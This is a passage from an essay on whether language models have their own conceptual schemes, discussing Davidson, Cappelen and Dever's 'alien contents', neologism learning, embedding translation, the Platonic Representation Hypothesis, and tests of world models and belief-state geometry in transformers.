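But the internal tests still require interpretation. A probe for gills might have learned to detect whatever the model groups with fish. It would then respond to whales even if the model merely had a broader concept of fish. The researcher could check the probe on crabs, which have gills but live on the sea floor, and on penguins, which swim but have lungs. These checks depend on other labels, which could also be wrong. She can still reach a well-supported answer if many tests agree, just as someone who hears a ketch called a yawl can consider the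 speaker's eyesight and view of the boat.

The results could also be mixed. The model might apply "fish" to seals but not to otters, and represent whales as having gills only in stories. Both readings would then need exceptions, and no further fact inside the model could decide between them, because the researcher's evidence already includes every weight and activation. A model's internals can settle many cases that its behaviour leaves open, but they may not reveal a sharp line between concept and belief.

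In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for attributing a mental state. It isn't necessary because a speaker might follow the rules of grammar using rough shortcuts that other people have corrected over time. Someone who examined her brain as she spoke would find the shortcuts but not the rules. It isn't sufficient because the image that most strongly activates a neuron is only a pattern of pixels until a person calls it a dog's snout. Similarly, if the neurons active when you think about Aristotle formed the shape of Argentina, that would not mean you were thinking about Argentina.

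This is a good objection to inferring meanings from pictures, but it has less force against the tests for whales, which examine what a state responds to and what it does, as information and use principles require. Cappelen and Dever themselves accept that such findings could support conclusions about representation with further philosophical argument.

### Alien contents

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) suggest that AI systems may have "alien contents", meaning representational contents that no human language can express. In one of their examples, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. A data-mining system finds a common factor in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a weather system. The factor might be a known parasite, but it might also fit none of our categories. In that case we would at least know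 that the system was sorting things, and we might learn the category from examples. If a system redesigned its own way of making maps, we might not even be able to recognise its symbols and geometry as those of a map.

Davidson would reply that an interpreter can always find some translation. Cappelen and Dever answer that an interpreter might see that a system is sorting objects intelligently, yet find that none of her own categories groups them the same way. They add that Davidson's method might not apply to an AI system at all, because it works by attributing beliefs and desires, and the system might have neither.

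Davidson accepted that one language may have predicates that another lacks, so the data-mining system is not a counterexample to his view. The map-maker would be, but Davidson could ask why we should call its output a representation. Cappelen and Dever address this question by imagining someone who claims that a pet rock is saying "it's snowing" because of where its quartz crystals lie. They reject the claim because the position of crystals cannot explain how something comes to be true or false. For systems too alien to deal in truth and falsehood, they propose asking what representational contents are for, such as letting us assess whether an action was rational. An AI that guided an economy might meet this standard in its own way, since we could assess how well it did its job. The test is reasonable, but it makes it harder to call an output alien content when we don't know what the output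 is for.

*Going Whole Hog* repeats their second answer, but the answer fits poorly with the book's main thesis that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, with beliefs and desires. If that thesis is right, an interpreter can at least start interpreting ChatGPT, and the answer applies only to other systems.

The book also cites possible evidence of alien contents in a language model. Bills and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL, and most of the descriptions captured little of what the neurons did. GPT-4 tentatively associated one neuron with truth, skin or sun. The neuron might respond to a single category that people lack, but a simpler explanation is superposition, which leaves single neurons responding to several unrelated things.

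Cappelen and Dever argue that we could communicate even with a system whose contents we cannot translate. One method, which they call bridging, is to find something of ours that is similar to the system's content, overlaps with it, or plays a similar role. For example, some philosophers would say that "ouch", which expresses pain, and "I am in pain", which reports it, have quite different kinds of meaning, but we can usually respond to one as we would to the other.

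The second method, integration, is to adopt the system's content. We could introduce the word "gloobish" to mean "having whatever feature makes the AI's red light flash". That is easy but achieves little more than quoting the system. It would be better if "gloobish" meant the feature itself, just as a patient can talk about a disease that only her doctor can identify. Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether we can borrow meanings from an AI like this, because deferring to someone may require thinking that they know more than we do. Interpretability researchers who refer to an SAE entry by its number are still at the stage of quoting, because they can mention the category but cannot yet use it to describe anything else.

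### New words for a model

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for concepts that people or machines lack. They assume that people and machines have different concepts. As an example of people learning a machine's concepts, they cite Schut and colleagues (2023), who extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all of whom have held a world title.

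A new word can also keep people from assuming that a model's concept matches a human one. Researchers found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a review was positive and called it a "sentiment neuron". If they had given it an unfamiliar name, they might have been more likely to look for differences from human sentiment. But Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that a long enough English description may exist for any concept, so their proposal does not require concepts that English cannot express. They want new words because these are short and combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat".

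Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on the language model Gemma-3-4B-IT. For each of seven properties, they added a new word to the model's vocabulary and trained only that word's vector, using 2,100 examples. Each example had a question, a request such as "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the blank, and an answer with that property. They then tested the words on 100 other questions.

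They then asked Gemma what a new word meant. To check the explanation, they substituted it for the word and looked for the same effect on the answers. The scores show how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers each wording closed. For example, the usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence training answers averaged 1.2. A score above 100% means the effect went beyond the training answers.

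| Property of the answers | New word | Gemma's long description | Gemma's best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average for all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma could usually translate its new word into a long English description, though rarely into a single word. Frequent use of "like" was an exception. The new word reliably produced this simple property, but Gemma's description of it mostly failed. A model can evidently use a category without being able to describe it, so a failed self-translation is poor evidence that the category is alien.

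A high score doesn't prove that two wordings mean the same thing, because the test compares what they do to the answers, and wordings with different meanings can have the same effect. For example, one of Gemma's descriptions of the "wrong answers" word mentioned truncated sentences and random characters, but not mistakes. That description could make answers worse without meaning the same as "wrong".

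In an earlier, informal experiment, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The effect was stronger in Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because it works as a synonym for these models but not for people. This odd use of an English word would not have troubled Davidson, because we can translate "lack" here as "brief". Both models come from Google, so the odd use may come from something shared in their training.

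People chose most of these properties, so the experiment mainly shows that a model can learn human categories. One further property came from a stronger Gemini model, and covered answers to which that model would assign a higher probability. The researchers trained a word for this property together with words for short answers and answers with numbers. They could then ask for different combinations of the three, whereas examples in the prompt did not reliably convey the probability property. The word for that property comes close to the better version of "gloobish", since people can use it in a request without being able to identify the right answers themselves.

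### Translating between two models

Researchers can also try to translate one model's vectors directly into another's. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduces vec2vec, which does this for embeddings, the vectors that some models compute for whole passages of text. It works without paired examples, meaning vectors from the two models that are known to represent the same passage.

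Vec2vec has an input adapter for each model, which converts that model's embeddings into a common format. A shared network processes the result, and an output adapter converts it into an embedding for either model. Training has two aims. An embedding translated into the other model's space and back should end up where it started, and embeddings of the same text should match in the common format, whichever model they came from. Since there are no paired embeddings to compare, the method uses adversarial training, which trains a second network to tell two sets of vectors apart and trains the translator to make them harder to distinguish.

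To see why this could work, suppose a collection of texts is 50% news, 30% recipes and 20% poems, and each model has one embedding for each kind. A translator that swapped recipes and poems could still undo the swap when translating back. But 30% of its output would be "poems", compared with 20% of the second model's real embeddings, and the second network could detect the difference. If the three kinds were equally common, the network couldn't tell the six possible matchings apart. Real embeddings have much more structure, which rules out many wrong matchings, but the method still needs two collections with a similar make-up. If one model had processed only legal documents and the other only recipes, training would push the translator to map legal embeddings to recipe embeddings.

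Davidson's interpreter matches a speaker's sentences with the circumstances in which the speaker accepts them, whereas vec2vec uses only the pattern of vectors. A good vec2vec translation would therefore show that the two models' patterns correspond, but not what either pattern represents. Someone would still have to read the texts to connect the vectors with human categories.

Two models with fully translatable embeddings would not have different schemes by Davidson's test. But the correspondence could come from the text they learned from, whose writers already shared categories. It could also come partly from the text whose embeddings are being translated, since random networks preserve some distinctions between their inputs. Researchers could test the second possibility by running vec2vec on two untrained models, and then the first by comparing models trained on very different texts.

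### Whether models converge on one scheme

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed a more ambitious explanation, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even when they have different designs or learn from different kinds of data. If so, translation would succeed because the representations reflect the same world, and not merely because of shared text.

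Much of the evidence consists of similarity scores that rise with model size. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two biases in such scores. First, the score expected by chance depends on how many entries the vectors have. Second, researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and larger models have more pairs. If each pair independently had a 1% chance of passing some threshold by luck, at least one of 100 pairs would pass 63% of the time.

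Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by comparing each score with the scores they got after shuffling which vectors belonged to which inputs. The trend towards convergence then largely disappeared for measures of overall geometry but remained for measures of local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes their further finding that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. For example, "key" might be at distance 1 from "lock" and 2 from "door" in one model, and at 5 and 6 in another. Gröger and colleagues call their weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

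Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying the correction to the best score across layers can itself remove the trend in overall geometry. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. They also point out that the original evidence, overlap between neighbours, meets only a weak standard of agreement, while the Platonic hypothesis requires the strongest.

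Even a perfect correction would rule out only chance agreement. Two models trained on the same web pages could agree on neighbours because English writers often mention keys and locks together, and shuffling would not detect this. Agreement between models trained on text and models trained on images would be better evidence, though people also chose the photographs the image models learned from.

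*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis lacks a criterion for what a representation is about, and connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If a state is active for both whales and distant submarines, it might represent whales and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "whale or submarine". Even if two models agreed on every input, that would not settle which reading is correct for either. The paper recommends studying what representations do in the tasks a system performs. A researcher could test whether a model then treats the submarine as an animal, for example whether it predicts that the submarine will come up to breathe.

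## Checking a model's categories against its inputs

A researcher who knows which sounds come from whales and which from submarines can see that a model has confused the two. But she is comparing the model's categories with her own, and a sceptic could reply that she has only found a difference between them. Davidson's attack on neutral content suggests a general argument that no check can do better:

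1. To check a scheme, we need something outside it to compare it with.
2. We can compare a scheme with its inputs only under some description of the inputs.
3. That description uses the checker's categories.
4. So every check compares one scheme with another, never a scheme with bare content.

### How far the argument reaches

Contradictions are an exception to Step 1. If a model outputs both "the key is in the drawer" and "the drawer is empty", we can tell that at least one is false without looking in the drawer. But a consistent scheme may still sort its inputs badly, and finding that out requires something outside the scheme.

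Step 2 is right, though the description can be minimal. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next. It only has to check whether the two tokens are the same, without anyone specifying what they mean. This is still a description because it relies on the tokenizer's units. A good match between the prediction and the next token also doesn't identify a conceptual scheme.

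Step 3 of the sceptic's argument is the weakest. A description of the inputs can come from a thermometer, a second network or the program that generated the inputs. People designed all of these, but they do not choose what the thermometer reads. The sceptic can fall back on the weaker claim that the description's categories come from outside the model, which is enough for step 4.

Comparing two independent descriptions can expose errors, which makes the conclusion less worrying than it sounds. Suppose a captioning model sorts 100 photographs into ketches and yawls, and a boatyard's records differ from the model's labels for ten of them. If both use the words in the same way, one of them is wrong about each of the ten boats, and someone can inspect the masts to find out which. The comparison would miss any mistake that the model had learned from captions written at the boatyard. It would also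 miss distinctions absent from both descriptions, such as hull timber, and it could not show that masts are the best way to classify boats.

### Sequences that lead to the same state

Knowing the process that produced the inputs gives researchers an especially useful description of them. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) considered processes that are deterministic finite automata. Such a machine has a finite number of states, and in each state it either forbids a given token or moves to one particular next state. A model that has learned the machine's categories should treat two sequences alike when they lead to the same state and differently when they don't.

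The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, implies that any two states of a machine with no superfluous states differ in the continuations they allow. A researcher can therefore test a model by looking only at which continuations it accepts, regardless of what the states are called. Vafa and colleagues counted a token as accepted if the model gave it a probability above 0.01.

A two-state machine represents a light that is initially off. It allows "on" only when the light is off, "off" only when the light is on, and "wait" at any time. Suppose a model uses only the latest token. It accepts "off" or "wait" after "on", "on" or "wait" after "off", and anything after "wait". If its top prediction is always "wait", the model would pass a test of whether its top prediction is legal, because "wait" is always legal.

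Sequence compression compares two sequences that lead to the same state. The model scores 1 if it accepts the same continuations after both, and 0 otherwise. "Wait" and "on off" both leave the light off, but the forgetful model accepts "off" after "wait" and rejects it after "on off", so it scores 0.

Sequence distinction compares two sequences that lead to different states, such as "on off" and "on". Some continuations are legal after "on off" but become illegal at their last token after "on". Up to a length of two tokens, these are "on" and "wait on". Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after "on off" and rejects after "on". The forgetful model accepts "on" only after "on off", but it accepts "wait on" after both sequences, so its recall is 1/2. Precision is the share of the continuations the model accepts only after "on off" that are actually legal only after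 "on off". For the forgetful model, the only such continuation is "on", which is correct, so its precision is 1.

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to transformers trained on taxi routes through a Manhattan street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions. Each state consisted of the current intersection and the destination. Some models learned from shortest paths, some from "noisy" shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and some from random walks.

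| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Low scores coincided with fragile behaviour. When the researchers replaced about 10% of the shortest-path model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, only 6% of its routes were valid. For the random-walk model, 51% of routes were valid even when they replaced about 75% of the turns. The street map they reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. A map built from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate looked much more like Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were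 very far from recovering the real street map.

### A good map and a lost taxi

A probe could read the current intersection from the random-walk model's activations 99% of the time, yet the model failed the compression test for half of the states. To find out why, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the model's activations on 146 pairs of routes from the test. The model had failed 94 of these pairs, but in all 146 the activations after both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection.

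Moving the destination further away while keeping the routes fixed made the continuations longer. Compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although both routes still decoded correctly in 99.8% of cases. The low scores therefore came mainly from the difficulty of the rest of the ride, not from a failure to recognise that two routes had reached the same place.

The model has a direction for each intersection, and these directions overlap because they occupy a small part of the activation space. The signal for the current intersection weakens late in a ride when the destination is still far away, a situation that was very rare in training. The direction for a wrong intersection can then become the most active, and the model may choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but illegal at the taxi's actual location. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal or removed the interference,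 the probability of illegal turns dropped substantially.

The evidence is stronger for intersections than for streets. The researchers inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the model a legal turn, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct intersection's direction did so for 76.6% of the streets. Still, the compression test had exposed a real error, although it suggested the wrong cause. The model's mistake is more like a false belief about where the taxi is than a different way of dividing up Manhattan, much as your companion might know what a ketch is and still misjudge the boat in front of him.

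*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 on the taxi data after a change to the training objective. A higher score could mean better categories or just fewer lost taxis, and only looking inside the network could show which. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) extends testing to processes that no finite automaton can describe, by searching for valid sequences after which a model chooses an illegal token. Passing that test is weak evidence about a model's categories, however, because the forgetful model would pass by always choosing "wait".

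### Kepler's orbits and Newton's forces

A known process can have more than one correct description, so the result of a check may depend on which description the researcher picks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of this choice. Their "inductive bias probe" tests which categories guide a model when it learns something new, and does not involve training a classifier on the model's activations.

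In the Othello test, researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a copy of the model on 100 labelled game sequences. They then looked at how the copy labelled other sequences, and repeated the procedure with 100 sets of random labels. If the model learns in terms of boards, it should give two sequences the same label whenever they produce the same board, and often give different labels when the boards differ. The test depends only on whether two boards are the same, so describing discs as "black" and "white" or as "mine" and "yours" gives the same result.

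A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, and an untrained one scored 0.71. For treating different boards differently, the trained model scored 0.62 and the untrained one scored 0.84. The trained model tended to merge boards that allowed the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a milder version of this in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions. So the board that earlier probes found in Othello-GPT can guide a network's next move without guiding what it learns about a new task.

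Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to output the force of gravity on each planet and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One depended only on a mass, not on distance. The program did find Newton's law when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

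Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to the inputs. The original transformer had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training it had no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to them during training, on a somewhat simpler version of the task. The network's representations then depended on how many earlier positions it could use.

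A linear probe recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) from the network given 100 positions, and the forces less well (about 0.9). The results were reversed for the network given only two positions, with an R² of 0.999 for the forces and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian, after Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network predicted positions more accurately.

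A researcher who tested only for forces would have judged the Keplerian network deficient, although it had found a correct description of the orbits. For one planet and a fixed sun, two successive positions are enough to calculate both the force and the ellipse, so the networks do not have different schemes by Davidson's test of translation. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newtonian description would carry over to radically new situations.

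Both groups acknowledge a limitation close to step 3 of the sceptical argument. Vafa and colleagues write that their measures require someone to specify a world model to test against, and Liu and colleagues write that a researcher must know what to probe for. Elliptical orbits were available as a second candidate because Kepler had proposed them four centuries earlier.

### What an ideal observer would believe

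A researcher with a theory of the process that generates the inputs can work out much more than which label an activation should have. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024), the inputs come from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An ideal observer knows how the hidden Markov model works but sees only the tokens, so she has to track the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities are called her belief state.

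In one of their examples, a process emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each stage a probability of 1/3. Suppose she sees a 0. The stage that emits 0 always produces it, the random stage does so half the time, and the stage that emits 1 never does. The stages therefore get weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 0, which she scales to 2/3, 1/3 and 0 so that they add up to 1. She now gives a probability of 2/3 to the fixed 1 coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If she then sees a 1, she knows that the next digit is random.

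In general, she updates her beliefs after a token x by the rule

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is her list of probabilities, and each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the machine emits x while moving from one given state to another. **1** is a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The observer's beliefs contain more than a prediction of the next digit. After either "01" or "10", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 if the observer saw "01", and has only a 1/4 chance of being 0 if the observer saw "10". A good predictor therefore has to distinguish the two histories, even though they give the same prediction for the next digit.

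Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, the beliefs an ideal observer can reach form a fractal when drawn this way. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3's tokens and fitted a linear map from its 64-number activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled which beliefs belonged to which inputs, the same procedure mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

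This is a harder test than predicting a label because the prediction can fail in many more ways. A probe for "singular" and "plural" succeeds if any boundary separates the two groups. Here the theory assigns an exact position to every input sequence before anyone examines the network. A linear map can stretch, turn or shift all the points together, but it cannot move one point by itself.

Mess3 produces a better picture than Shai and colleagues' second process, but it is weaker evidence. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that a linear map can convert Mess3's beliefs into next-token probabilities and back. A network that represented only those probabilities would therefore show the same fractal. The second process avoids this problem because many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token.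 Distances between points in the activations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² of 0.95) and differences in next-token probabilities much less well (0.31). The pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers, and they did not test whether the network uses it.

### What the known generator adds

A researcher who knows the generator can calculate the right belief for every input. But the generator's hidden states are not necessarily the correct categories, because infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same sequences. Shai and colleagues expect networks to match a minimal one, which depends only on how likely each possible future is after each past. If two hidden states give the same probabilities for all futures, nobody could learn from the tokens to tell them apart.

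This is a good answer to step 3, and it applies to the automata too. Even if the researcher wrote the generator, the categories she tests for depend on which pasts have the same futures, not on her names for the states. She still has to accept the division of the input into tokens and prediction as the standard. The comparison therefore assumes far less than a list of human labels does, though it is still not a comparison with bare content.

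Balcells and colleagues ran the test on six existing language models. They prompted each with 20,000 letters (F, Q and sometimes V) from each of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers changed the activations at the last ten letters to represent a different sequence of beliefs, the models' predictions shifted accordingly, but inserting random beliefs did not cause this shift. They grant that the models may represent something else from which beliefs happen to be decodable, and that the shift may come from the part of a belief that concerns the next token.

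*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) uses ordinary-looking documents instead of strings of three letters. A language model wrote the documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. The active direction usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens, then changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a second, smaller model on the documents alone. A probe on the second model's activations identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the ring and the first model's probabilities.

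A control model learned from documents in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven. Its activations encoded the ideal observer's beliefs almost as well, with an R² of 0.41 against 0.49, so most of the probe's success probably came from recognising each direction's effect on the text. The arrangement of the eight states is more informative. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, using only text from before the first change so that traces of a neighbouring state could not create a ring. A ring with the states in their true order fitted these averages better than a ring in any of the other 2,519 possible orders, though it explained only 38% of the variation. In the control model, the true order fitted no better than a typical one.

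The eight directions had nothing else in common, so the second model must have learned the ring from the order in which the states followed each other. Jerpelea could verify the ring arrangement without names for the states. But he knew only the variable he had planted, and his ideal observer relied on another language model's account of everything else in the text.

### Text without a known generator

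For natural text, nobody can calculate what an ideal observer would believe, so a researcher has to look separately for distinctions the model ignores and for distinctions it makes that nobody has named.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a model learns only distinctions that at least sometimes help it predict text. That seems right if we count help with predictions many tokens later. Probes are a poor guide to which distinctions a model has learned, since they can succeed even on untrained networks.

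A researcher who already has a distinction in mind can adapt the distinction test. She collects passages that differ in that respect, compares the model's continuations over many tokens, and checks whether the model can learn a new task that depends on the difference. If she has no distinction in mind, she can compare the model's predictions with those of another model.

Suppose bakers at high altitude use a little less sugar, but one model predicts the same amounts for them as for everyone else. If a second model predicts the sugar in their recipes better, it is using something in the text that the first does not. The comparison needs only the tokens, so nobody has to think of altitude. It would miss any distinction that neither model uses, and anything that leaves no trace in the text.

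A version of the compression test can give a first hint of distinctions that the model draws but nobody has named. The researcher takes passages that people regard as equivalent, such as paraphrases, and looks for pairs that the model continues differently. As the taxi model shows, the continuations may differ only because the model doesn't reliably recognise equivalent passages, so she would want to see the same difference in many pairs.

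SAEs can suggest candidates directly, as when Bhalla and colleagues found an unlabelled shape that tracks uncertainty in scientific measurements. Beckmann and Queloz expect some of a model's features to match no human concept. A candidate would still have to survive retraining and comparison with a randomised network. Jerpelea's documents could be used to measure how well SAEs find such features. A researcher could train an SAE on the second model's activations and check whether it recovers the eight planted states without labels for them.

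A researcher can also check a candidate category against the text before she has any idea what to call it. If erasing the candidate's direction makes the model's predictions worse on new passages where it is active, but doesn't affect other passages, the candidate tracks something that matters for what comes next.
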